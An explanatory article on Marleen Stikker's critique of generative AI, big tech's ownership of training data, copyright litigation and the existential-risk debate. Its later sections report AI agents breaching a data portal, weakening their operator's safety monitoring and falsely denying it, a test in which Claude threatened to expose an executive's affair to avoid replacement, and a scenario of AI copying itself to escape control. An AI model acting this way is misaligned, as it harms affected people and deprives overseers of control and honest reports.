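# Marleen Stikker's criticism of generative AI and of big tech's power over it

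## Who Marleen Stikker is and where her criticism comes from

Marleen Stikker (born 1962) is a Dutch internet pioneer. She directs Waag Futurelab, the Amsterdam research institute for technology and society that she co-founded in 1994, and she has criticised the power of technology companies since the 1990s. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, she extended this criticism to generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound after training on very large collections of existing work. Her chief complaint is that a few companies, mostly American, own and control these systems, which they built on other people's work. She wants the public to govern AI and hold part of it in common.

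Stikker calls these companies big tech, meaning the few firms that own the dominant platforms, cloud services and AI models. In *Big Tech en de weerbaarheid van democratische rechtsstaat*, a paper for the Dutch Senate, Stikker (2025) defines the term as the concentration of infrastructure, services and data in the hands of a few companies. She adds that the digital public domain, critical infrastructure, government information and language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) should never be in private hands. She sees a language model as closer to a waterworks than to a consumer product, a view she formed by watching what happened to the internet.

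### De Digitale Stad, Waag and the 2019 book

In 1993 Stikker started De Digitale Stad ("The Digital City"). In *Het internet is stuk*, Stikker (2019) presents it as the first Dutch virtual community and a provider of free internet access. She has since called it a social network that existed before the term did. To her, the most important difference from later social networks is that De Digitale Stad did not exploit its residents' data.

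The media theorist Geert Lovink was also involved. According to the University of Amsterdam's *The internet is headed for a point of no return* (2022), the founders imagined a decentralised network that citizens would maintain for citizens. Lovink said of this effort, "We lost that battle in spectacular fashion."

Stikker set up Waag the following year with Caroline Nevejan, according to PublicSpaces' *Marleen Stikker*. The institute combines research with making things in its own workshops for digital fabrication, biology and textiles. Waag Futurelab's *Current projects* includes an EU-wide effort to give people control over their online identity and a "Chamber of Commons". A commons is a resource that the community using it governs under shared rules, and that neither the state nor a profit-seeking company owns. The list also includes Fairphone, a smartphone whose makers aim to avoid harm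 to people and the environment at every step of production. Fairphone became a spin-off company, and Stikker cites it with some pride, so she does not object to companies or to selling things. She opposes concentration and an economy that puts shareholders first.

Her book appeared in 2019, a year after she was the guest for three hours on *Zomergasten*, a well-known Dutch television interview programme. Its title means "The internet is broken", and its subtitle "but we can repair it". According to Waag Futurelab's *The internet is broken*, the pioneers tried to build the internet on democratic values, but big money and tech giants took it over, and the public let them.

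Stikker describes the takeover as surveillance capitalism, a term from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. In this business model, a company offers a service, often free, and records what people do while they use it. It uses the records to predict what they will do next and sells the predictions, mainly to advertisers, who use them to influence behaviour. More records make better predictions, so the company always has a reason to watch more of people's lives and keep them on the service longer. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *AUAS students must be critical about digitalisation* (2021) reports that when Stikker took up a teaching post that year, she named two rights that a fairer internet would protect: the right to be free of manipulation and the right not to feel constantly watched. These rights closely match the two parts of Zuboff's model, influencing people's behaviour and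 recording it.

### The lesson she draws from the 1990s

In her May 2023 essay *AI en Big Tech*, Stikker uses a forgotten policy document to explain how a public space without data harvesting gave way to platforms that depend on it. The document is the Dutch government's 1994 national action plan for the "electronic highways". In it, the government wrote that a public domain exists alongside the market and that the state has a special responsibility for it. The government derived this domain from citizens' fundamental rights and named three: freedom of information and communication, protection of private life, and orderly rules for social and commercial dealings.

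Nothing came of it, according to Stikker. In the 1990s the state put its faith in the market, privatised one public utility after another, and left the digital domain to companies too. Legislation came only after scandals. Edward Snowden revealed mass interception by the US National Security Agency, and Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to manipulate voters. The European Union then produced a privacy law, the GDPR, and later its two laws on platforms. By then broadcasters, theatre companies and individual artists already depended on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to reach an audience. Stikker concludes that the Netherlands could have prevented this by investing in the public digital domain thirty years earlier.

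The first half of this account is well supported, since the plan exists and its wording is clear. It is much harder to show that a publicly funded network would have kept its users once slicker commercial ones arrived, even though officials saw the need for a public domain in 1994. Recent Dutch experience is discouraging. *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech*, by the journalist Peter Olsthoorn in Netkwesties, describes PubHubs, a social network with strong privacy protection. The computer scientist Bart Jacobs spent five years developing its technology, but hardly anyone has shown interest. Hyves, an old Dutch network that recently relaunched, grew quickly at first but could not sustain that growth.

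Stikker could point out, though, that both projects began when nearly everyone was already on the American platforms, whereas in 1994 nobody was. If alternatives fail because they start late, the failures support her view about timing but also count against her hopes for alternatives today.

Stikker's concern about timing carries over to AI. In the 2023 essay, she worries that politicians will again move too slowly, as they did with Netflix. Some twenty-five years after the company's founding, the Dutch parliament was still working on a bill to make the big streaming services invest 5 percent of their Dutch turnover in Dutch productions. On that schedule, rules for generative AI would arrive in the late 2040s. She therefore asks whether the state should act at once and place the collections of training data under public supervision, as an "AI data commons".

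Stikker also concludes from this history that governments subsidise innovation by private firms and get no control in return. She wants the results of public investment to stay public.

Both points depend on Stikker's view that people make technology and are answerable for it. She goes back to the Greek *techne*, meaning art or making, to argue that technology does not arise naturally or come from a higher power. If the commercial internet had been inevitable, the government's inaction after 1994 would have made no difference and there would be nothing to learn from it.

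The parallel with AI is imperfect, partly because generative AI cannot easily start as a local initiative, as De Digitale Stad did. Stikker said in September 2023, in Cursor's *Education sector should demand compensation from AI companies*, that only a few private parties have enough capital to gather and use data on the scale required. A state that wanted to avoid the mistake of 1994 would have to spend far more than it would have needed to then, and it would be competing with companies that already had a lead.

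### What she said about AI before ChatGPT

Stikker had worked out most of this before generative AI became a public issue. The best evidence is Ad Valvas' *Build your own mail server, it’s really not rocket science*, an interview in VU Amsterdam's independent newspaper. The online copy is dated August 2026, but the interview is years older. The interviewer introduces her as an honorary doctor of the university, a title she received on 11 November 2021, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Marleen Stikker to receive honorary doctorate from VU* (2021). She also describes the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act as still under way, and the EU adopted them in September and October 2022. She therefore most likely gave the interview between November 2021 and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

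There she discussed the Dutch national research programme on AI, which included ELSA Labs, where lawyers and social scientists study AI's ethical, legal and societal aspects. Stikker told Ad Valvas that these labs had little influence on research they should have been directing. She wanted the country to develop AI that fits the constitutional state and fundamental rights, rather than AI for the benefit of "The Netherlands Inc." This meant deciding on the values before building the system.

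She was also already complaining of a "religious mystification" of digital technology, a story in which humans have no choice but to merge with a higher intelligence. She answered that we do not even know what intelligence or consciousness is. That is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions about AI, but it also makes it hard to claim that a machine will never be intelligent.

Other parts of the interview reappear in her later work with new examples. She said that people who download an app have nothing like the intricate system of rules and inspection that supermarket customers can rely on. In 2023 she would compare software with medicines instead of food. She also said, without giving a source, that organisations cannot check ninety percent of the software they use for accountability or for what happens to the data. She urged universities to run more of their own systems, beginning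 with the mail server, because outsourcing makes them lose their capacity to innovate and their strategic autonomy, meaning the ability to keep working and making decisions without a foreign supplier's consent.

Stikker's criticism did change in two ways after ChatGPT. In the interview, "data" means personal data. She compares selling it to selling parts of one's body, and concludes that a user's consent is too weak a legal ground for handing it over. From 2023 she extends the complaint to literature, images, music and whole languages. The second change is in whom she blames. In the interview, she blames the Dutch state nearly as much as the companies. Her main example is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused parents of fraud. She said the tax authorities had enormous amounts of data while the victims did not even have legal counsel, and that every euro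 the government spent on algorithms widened the gap. This earlier suspicion of the state is slightly at odds with her later call for public supervision of AI. It may explain why she keeps returning to the commons, which is public but doesn't belong to the government.

### Her posts and her own stake

As of late 2026, Stikker runs Waag and sits on the AWTI, the council that advises the Dutch government and parliament on science, technology and innovation. She joined the council in 2020, and Computable reports that ministers reappointed her for four more years, which should take her to about 2028. In May 2025 she was also a member of the Amsterdam Economic Board and Professor of Practice at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, where she had held that post since January 2021. It is less certain that she still holds those two positions.

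Stikker directs Waag Futurelab, an institute that builds the kind of alternatives she recommends. On 23 October 2026 it opened oso.social, its alternative to big tech's social media, for public testing, with a beta version due in January 2027. Stikker said at the launch that "complaining is pointless" and that the answer was to make things oneself. One of the institute's AI projects aims to bring the benefits of generative AI to theatre, dance and game design. Waag Futurelab's *Veranderend nieuwsgebruik vraagt om technologie die past* describes another, in which researchers study whether European and open-source language models can make news organisations more independent.

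This gives her practical knowledge that many critics of big tech lack, and an interest in the outcome. Olsthoorn reports that Waag received 4.4 million euros in subsidies in 2025, up from 3.6 million the year before, and that its regular funders are the ministry of culture, the city of Amsterdam and the European Commission. When Stikker asks governments to invest in public technology, her own institute is an obvious candidate for the money. Her arguments should still be judged on their merits, but her assurances that the alternatives are ready deserve a closer check than her diagnosis of the problem. Oso.social, for example, keeps its data on German servers but relies on the moderation of Bluesky, an American company, until its own is running, as Netkwesties notes.

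### Main statements, 2023 to 2026

Stikker has made her case about AI mostly in essays, interviews and talks. In May 2025 she announced a second book, *Internet Survival Gids* ("Internet Survival Guide"), for that September, but no edition had come to light by December 2026. Her main statements and appearances since ChatGPT are these:

- May 2023: the essay on AI and big tech, in issue 135 of *Boekman*, a Dutch journal on art, culture and policy.
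- September 2023: the interview with Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, in the month she spoke at the opening of the academic year at Erasmus University Rotterdam.
- 2024, 2025 and 2026: talks at the yearly conference of PublicSpaces, a coalition of Dutch public broadcasters, museums, libraries and other institutions that Waag helped to start.
- 21 and 26 May 2025: the position paper for the Dutch Senate, then her testimony at the Senate's expert meeting on big tech and democracy.
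- 30 June 2025: a radio conversation about a new biography of OpenAI's Sam Altman, which Waag Futurelab's *Marleen Stikker talks AI on NPO Radio 1* announces.
- Spring 2026, probably late March: a podcast interview with an investigative news outlet, Follow the Money's *Internetpionier Marleen Stikker*.
- 28 April 2026: a recorded dialogue with Frits Bussemaker of the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age, I4ADA's *Marleen Stikker* (2026).
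- 23 October 2026: her statement at the launch of oso.social, during Dutch Design Week.

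## Her charge that AI companies took data and culture that was not theirs

Stikker made this charge most fully in the May 2023 essay. She writes that generative AI is new in that the artwork itself has become a tool. A paintbrush contains no paintings, but an image generator works only because its makers trained it on millions of existing pictures. Music, images, video and text are now raw materials, and anyone can type a request for something in the style of Mondrian or the Beatles.

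Stikker's example of work used without its makers' consent is DeviantArt, an online platform that artists and art lovers set up more than twenty years ago. Artists who joined had to share a digital copy of their work, and the platform built up a collection of many millions of pieces. AI companies used this collection to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Stikker also argues that generative AI shifts income from makers to big tech and its shareholders, as when a magazine's picture editor writes a prompt instead of hiring a photographer. She adds that these companies generally pay no tax and so contribute nothing to public arts funding. This is overstated, since they do pay tax, though often less than governments would like. She gives no figures for the income that makers have lost, but makers in some trades have lost income. Boekman's *Werk aan de winkel*, a May 2025 interview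 with Stikker and the director of the Dutch broadcasting archive, mentions the voice actor Diederik Ebbinge, who lost his work for the supermarket chain Aldi to a computer.

Copyright law could in principle deal with all of this, but Stikker thinks the issue is more fundamental. She asks whether a handful of companies should hold everything culture has produced, including what is free for anyone to use. She also asks whether language is fundamentally a common good. Nobody owns Dutch, which its speakers made together, and a company that trains a model on it sells them a product made from it. Two years later she told the Dutch Senate, "We have given our language away," and described a conference where software transcribing the speakers on a screen made a mistake in nearly every sentence.

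In the 2025 interview, Boekman quotes her calling the training "the greatest cultural robbery in the history of humanity" and speaking of stolen property rights. The training probably has no precedent in the number of works copied. But a writer whose novel goes into a training collection still has the novel, and Dutch speakers still have Dutch, though they lose control over how these are used, and perhaps income.

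The robbery claim and the common-good claim also call for different remedies. If companies stole property, they should pay the owners, but payment does not solve the problem if they took private control of something that belonged to everyone. A company that had licensed every book in the Netherlands would still control the resulting model.

### What outsiders can see

Stikker told Cursor in September 2023 that the question of whose data a model trains on is "an issue of power". Outsiders can rarely answer that question, and *Generative AI*, a Rathenau Instituut study for the Dutch interior ministry, explains why. Developers collect text, photos and video from the web, social media, books and datasets that they buy, then filter the material with algorithms and human work before training the model. The institute considers development truly open only if anyone can view the source code, the datasets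 and the other training information. It gives BLOOM, a model built by a collective of scientists and developers, as an example.

She also objects to the warning that a chatbot may be wrong. She says companies use it to evade their responsibility in a way that a human being could not. Her two complaints reinforce each other, because users who follow the warning and check an answer cannot trace it to the works behind it. Chatbots that search the web now link to the pages they used, which helps users check those answers, but the links don't cover what the model learned in training.

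The EU has gone part of the way towards what she wants. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of the training content and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for older models. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the names of the main datasets and of the top tenth of the web domains the company scraped, ranked by amount of content. It does not include individual works, so a photographer cannot learn from it whether a company trained a model on her pictures. Enforcement has barely begun, because the Commission could not fine companies under these rules until 2 August 2026.

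### Personal data and the integrity of the person

Stikker had compared selling one's data to selling parts of one's body before ChatGPT, and at the Senate hearing of May 2025 she based a legal proposal on the comparison. According to Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025), she said that European privacy rules treat people as consumers who may accept or refuse a company's request for their data. Society does not let people sell their organs to make a living, even if they consent. She wants the law to protect the "integrity of the person" in digital life in the same way, and she accepts that this would ban almost all of today's data collection.

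Her account of the law is not quite right. The GDPR rests on a fundamental right to data protection in the EU's Charter, and consent is only one of six grounds on which it allows companies to use personal data. From her point of view that may be worse, because companies can sometimes use the data without asking. On 27 May 2025, the day after she testified, Meta began to train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It did not ask for their consent but relied on its own "legitimate interest" and let users object. A court in Cologne had refused on 23 May to stop it.

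The comparison with organs has a weakness, though. A person who sells a kidney loses it, whereas a hospital or a navigation app can use someone's data and leave that person better off. A near-total ban would need exceptions for such uses, and most of the political dispute would be about those exceptions.

Stikker also told the senators that companies collect 20,000 data points a day from each of us through our phones, including whether we read lying down. She gave no source, and none has come to light. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, another expert at the hearing, repeated the number and credited Stikker. That is about one data point every four seconds, which a phone's motion sensor could produce by itself, so the figure is hard to interpret without a definition of a data point.

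### Whether it is theft: the case of Waag's website

Stikker told Cursor that AI companies had "looted" Waag's website, although its Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use. She did not say which companies or how she knew. A photograph of her on Waag Futurelab's site, for example, is labelled BY-NC-SA, which means anyone may reuse it if they credit the photographer, make no commercial use of it and share adaptations on the same terms. Suppose an AI company's crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, downloads the photograph to train a commercial model.

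Downloading makes a copy, so the company needs either permission or an exception in the law. The licence gives no permission because the use is commercial. But EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of digital material. Scientific institutions may mine freely for research. Companies may also mine if they obtained the material lawfully and the owner has not expressly reserved the rights, according to *Auteursrecht geschonden door Zuckerberg niet zeuren maar profiteren* in Wynia's Week.

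Waag's site is open to everyone, so the company meets the first condition. The second depends on whether the label counts as a reservation. Waag can argue that a ban on commercial use is an express reservation. The company can reply that owners should reserve their rights online in machine-readable form, and that a Creative Commons licence, by its own terms, does not apply where the law already allows the use.

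A ruling by Hamburg's higher regional court in December 2025 helps the company. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled image collections for AI training. The website that showed his photograph banned automated programs in ordinary English, but the judges held that in 2021, when LAION made its copy, software could not read this as a reservation of rights. Waag is in a somewhat better position because Creative Commons licences also come in a version that software can read, but it could not be sure of winning.

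If the label counts, the company infringed copyright and owes damages; otherwise it acted lawfully. Neither case is theft, which in Dutch criminal law means taking a good away from its owner.

Waag could have strengthened its case by adding an instruction to crawlers in its site's settings. In the same interview, Stikker praised The Guardian for blocking OpenAI and urged universities to do the same. But site owners need the name of OpenAI's crawler to block it, and OpenAI had published that name only the month before, long after it had trained ChatGPT. The right to refuse was of little use to people who learned about it after the copying was done. And if OpenAI made its copies in the United States, American law governs them anyway.

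### What the courts have decided

Under the American doctrine of fair use, judges weigh, among other things, whether the new use transforms the work and whether it damages the market for the original. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counts 138 copyright suits against AI companies as of 29 August. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports that rights holders filed eight more in November.

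The best-known sum comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit authors brought against the maker of the Claude models. According to the law scholar Contreras (2026), the June 2025 ruling held that training a language model on books was fair use, but building a general library out of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars, roughly 3,000 dollars a book, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Anthropic had lost only on the piracy, although people often cite the sum as the price of training without permission.

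In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, another judge thought such training would usually not be fair use. Meta still won because, as Contreras puts it, the authors' lawyers argued the case poorly.

The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law to train a competing legal search engine, and the appeals court in Philadelphia rejected its fair use defence, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Mills takes the ruling to exclude fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That reading would decide many of the pending suits in the owners' favour, but it is probably too broad. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI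 case. The full title of Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the outcome a disservice to fair use.

Stikker warned in 2023 that these legal battles would take a while. The artists' suit over Stable Diffusion and DeviantArt, which she mentioned then, was still on the list of cases in August 2026.

European judges disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion does not contain such copies, and rejected most of the claim by the picture agency Getty Images. Getty had already dropped its complaint about the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, because users could get the models to reproduce them almost word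 for word. It found OpenAI liable to GEMA, the German music rights society, but did not set the amount of damages. Both rulings came from first-instance courts and could be appealed.

A Hungarian court has referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answers bind Dutch judges. *AI, auteursrecht en stijlnabootsing* (Visser, 2025) describes the case, *Like Company v. Google*, which began after Google's chatbot gave a user a summary of a news article about a Hungarian singer's dream for Lake Balaton.

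### Training as learning

AI companies defend themselves by pointing out that copyright protects a particular expression, not facts, ideas or styles. A student who reads a thousand novels and then writes one in a similar style owes their authors nothing. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that it predicts the next word better, and for most works, nobody can recover the text from the model. On this view, the company has learned from the books without taking anything. Many judges are sympathetic. *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that represents OpenAI, describes a developing consensus that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative".

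The defence should also trouble Stikker because she objects to big tech's power over AI. If every developer had to buy licences for everything, universities and small firms could not afford them, and the richest companies would gain even more control over AI.

In the Cursor interview, she answered that people can read all this material too, but that the effects are of a different order when an AI program does it. She was thinking mainly of disinformation. The judge in the Meta case made a similar point about markets, saying that a student who has learned to write produces a few books, while a model can produce enough to crowd the originals out of the market. The companies' argument is strongest for a single work that a model was lawfully trained on and cannot reproduce. It is much weaker for pirated books, memorised lyrics, and photographers whose clients now generate images with a prompt.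 It does not address her claim about language as a common good, because copyright has never protected a language.

### Suing, refusing and expropriating

Stikker thought it would be "interesting to explore whether a claim can be made" for compensation to universities. Cursor's headline presented this as a demand. She argued that companies had absorbed scientific knowledge on improper grounds and then marketed a flawed product that was damaging higher education at great cost. Academics often sign their copyright over to publishers, so a publisher such as Elsevier might collect any compensation for the use of that knowledge. To claim for the damage, a university would have to show that the company caused it, and not the students who used the product against the rules.

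Stikker advises libraries, publishers and museums not to give their collections away to tech companies. This advice fits the law best, because a clear refusal removes the exception that companies rely on. But if good Dutch text stays out of American models, their Dutch will remain as poor as she complained it was. She would presumably send the text to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model built with public money on lawfully obtained data.

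Stikker's 2023 essay goes much further by proposing a publicly supervised AI data commons, for which the state would expropriate (*onteigenen*) the companies' training collections. She concedes that this may be radical, but says that AI's impact is too. The Dutch state could hardly seize files in an American data centre, and it would owe compensation for anything it did seize. A more serious problem is that a photographer who never agreed to let a company use her pictures has not agreed to let a public body use them either. Expropriation would therefore repeat the wrong that Stikker starts from, unless her real complaint is that shared culture ended up in private hands.

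By 2025 Stikker had moved to a milder proposal. Her Senate paper lists data commons among the principles for European technology, next to open standards and privacy by design. She told the senators that the community should hold the core, with room for businesses around it, and that she would rather not leave everything to the government. She also complained that the writers and scientists whose books supply the words had not been invited to the discussion about a Dutch model. If they joined a commons by choice, it would have the consent that the companies' collections and her 2023 plan both lack, but it would be far smaller than what the companies scraped.

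## Whether the danger lies in AI itself or in the companies that own it

A public data commons makes sense only if people control AI and if the open question is which people should. Some of the best-known AI researchers doubt that anyone will stay in control. They worry about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If they are right, moving a dangerous system from a company to a public body would not make it safe.

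In September 2023 Stikker told Cursor that criticism of AI comes from two movements. She rejects the first, which predicts that AI will subjugate humans and "mostly comes from the tech industry itself". Her example was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was travelling around Europe saying that humanity was at stake. The second movement, to which she belongs, looks at the problems AI already causes, starting with whose data it trains on.

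Stikker calls it mystification when the first movement presents AI as an independent, superhuman force and so hides the people who own it. She thinks this works by frightening society, which no longer knows what to do and turns for help to "the same prophets of doom who threw AI over us".

Stikker makes several claims, and some can be true while others are false. She says AI is computing and not intelligence, that it has no motives while its owners do, and that the talk of doom is mostly advertising. She also says Altman called for regulation while his company lobbied against it, which is the easiest claim to check.

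### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its rules. A month later TIME magazine published an account of OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, using documents obtained from the European Commission. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI responded that policymakers had asked for its views.

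So the company did lobby for lighter rules, as Stikker said. It is harder to tell whether Altman was insincere. The paper predates both ChatGPT and his European tour, and someone can consistently want licences for future systems and lighter rules for GPT-3. The position was convenient, though, because the strict rules would apply mainly to products that nobody was selling yet.

The claim that such warnings are advertising has a similar problem. A company that warns its product might end humanity does tell investors that the product is powerful, but it can profit from the warning even if the warning is true. The profit is therefore a reason for outsiders to check the warning rather than dismiss it.

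### Warnings from outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. That month he and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, which may be why Stikker took it as the industry's view. But the worry is older than the industry, since Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control.

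In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that companies are trying to build systems that plan and act by themselves, but nobody yet knows how to make sure these systems pursue the goals their makers intended. A capable system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to other servers so that nobody could stop it. If it were better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, they might never regain control.

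This argument does not require a machine to be conscious or to want power for its own sake, but Stikker mostly answers a different argument. According to HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023), she said "nonsense" when asked whether AI might soon lead a life of its own. In 2025 she told Boekman that people talk a lot of nonsense about future AI that will be conscious and govern us. She may well be right about consciousness, but a system could escape control without being conscious.

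She would have a stronger case if she asked how likely this is. The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped to write, came out in February 2026. It concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was. That is much more cautious than the prophecy Stikker describes. Bengio and Hinton have also conceded little to the companies' interests. They wrote in their 2024 article that governments should be ready to halt the development of dangerous systems.

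### A "Reader's Digest" that refutes a hypothesis

Stikker's scientific objection is that human intelligence is "many times more complex and ingenious than computing". She told Cursor that a language model produces text without real meaning, "a sort of Reader's Digest" of its sources. This was a useful warning to students in 2023, because ChatGPT often gave fluent answers that were wrong. She suggested that people ask it about a subject they knew well to see this for themselves.

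It does not describe what the strongest systems did in 2026. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with its size. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, so a digest of the existing literature would have repeated it. Anthropic reported that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

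Stikker could still correctly call this computing, but everything a computer does is computing, so the word sets no limit on what AI can do. Whether such a system understands its proof is a fair philosophical question, but the answer makes no difference to anyone whose work or security depends on the result.

The proofs are not evidence about the systems' motives, because researchers chose the problems or at least set the systems to work on them. But they make her question about ownership more important, because both companies made these discoveries with their own systems, and Anthropic's was an internal model that outsiders could not use.

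### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In 2025 Stikker told Boekman that AI is not independent and "has no motives of its own", but that the owners, companies and investors are motivated by profit and power, "so we have to keep an eye on them". She added that images of doom keep people from seeing what AI is now and who decides about it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by operating software, offer the best test of this question. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In June one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age reports that the government learned of it only in September. ABC News describes two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing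 so.

An owner's motive is hard to see in those last two cases. OpenAI gains nothing when its own monitoring fails, so anyone watching only the company's interests would have missed the danger. The cases also don't show that the agents had motives in any full sense. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, but that it could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps trying to finish its task when it should stop. A system can do harm in pursuit of a goal without wanting anything, and the Science article describes something similar on a far larger scale.

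The incidents support Stikker's view of responsibility. OpenAI trained the agents, decided what they could access and put them to work. If a company told a government that its AI had acted on its own, that would be mystification in her sense. But she is wrong to infer from the owners' responsibility that they are in control. People are often responsible for things they failed to control, and that seems to describe this case more accurately.

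### Whether the two worries compete

Stikker also told Cursor that existential risk distracts from what is really going on. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this claim in 2025, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. In general, people were more concerned about the immediate harms. But the experiments measured only public opinion, and ministers with limited time for AI may still have to choose which risks to address.

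A Dutch policy document suggests that politicians can worry about both AI itself and the companies that own it. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a 2026 note to parliament, Dassen, the leader of the small pro-European party Volt, uses a test by Anthropic to argue that AI needs urgent attention. The company had its model Claude manage the email of a fictional firm, where Claude discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Claude. It threatened to reveal the affair. Dassen takes this as a sign of lost control and says the model had developed a goal of self-preservation that nobody gave it. He leaves out that Anthropic had deliberately built the scenario to leave Claude few other options. In the note's introduction, he also complains that the Netherlands depends far too much on private American technology companies.

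Dassen's proposals address both dangers. To guard against loss of control, he wants a treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons and a mechanism inside AI chips to verify how their owners use them. To limit corporate power, he wants a seat for government and citizens on the boards of the largest technology companies, and a "golden share", which normally carries a veto, in AI firms that the state supports. Some of his measures would serve both purposes. The threat of prosecuting executives who break AI rules, for example, could help enforce rules that protect privacy as well as rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

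Dassen also counted the AI motions in the Dutch parliament up to May 2026. Forty were about opportunities, and seven of these asked for deregulation. Twenty-nine expressed concern, but only eight asked the government to regulate. In The Hague, enthusiasm for AI is more likely than fear of extinction to have drawn attention away from Stikker's concerns.

The remedies conflict, though. A non-proliferation treaty would keep the most powerful AI in a few closely watched hands, while Stikker wants technology to be open and decentralised, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. This hardly matters for small models. For a system that could break into a well-defended network, someone would have to decide whether concentrated power or wide access is the greater danger, and her division into two movements doesn't help with that decision.

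### From doom to salvation

Since 2023, the story that Stikker attacks has changed from doom to salvation. When she discussed the biography of Altman on Dutch radio in June 2025, Waag Futurelab summed up Altman's message as the claim that AI can save humanity, and asked what it means when one individual has so much power. A month earlier, she had told the Senate that we keep believing AI will save us because human intelligence supposedly falls short. In her view, people who expect either ruin or rescue from AI stop asking who runs it.

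She told the senators that this ideology ends in transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed the limits of body and mind. As the Eerste Kamer records, she pictured people with implanted lenses and cables in their brains, permanently connected to an AI agent. She called this a story about the business model of AI companies, which invest hundreds of billions in the hope that everyone will believe it. Earlier in the hearing, she had said that humanity survives in Elon Musk's plans for Mars, but that "all of us" no longer really matter. This is perhaps her most interesting reply to the first movement, because it suggests that a person can care about humanity in the abstract and neglect the people who are alive. The argument is stronger against Musk than against Bengio, because extinction would kill those people too.

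Stikker would rather ask when people are happy. She told the Senate that people are becoming terribly lonely with their "AI love", while the industry offers more AI as the cure. The evidence supports a weaker claim. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that tens of millions of people use companion apps and that a small share of them show signs of increasing loneliness. In a 2025 trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly a thousand ChatGPT users for four weeks, and those who used it most each day were lonelier. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more.

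Stikker's latest concern is that we are outsourcing our thinking to AI. She and the writer and philosopher Maxim Februari expressed this worry in the business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad in June 2026, according to Drimble's *Wat gebeurt er als een samenleving denken uitbesteedt aan AI?* (2026). The two movements come close to each other on this point. HP/De Tijd's interview *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* (2026) asked two other Dutch technology experts, Felienne Hermans and Bert Hubert, whether AI could really wipe out humanity, but its headline was about the more ordinary concern that with an AI brain you can no longer finish a sentence yourself.

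This worry doesn't depend on whether AI is intelligent, since people can lose a skill by relying on a pocket calculator. There is some evidence for it in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a short test before release would miss this kind of harm.

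### Admitting AI like a medicine

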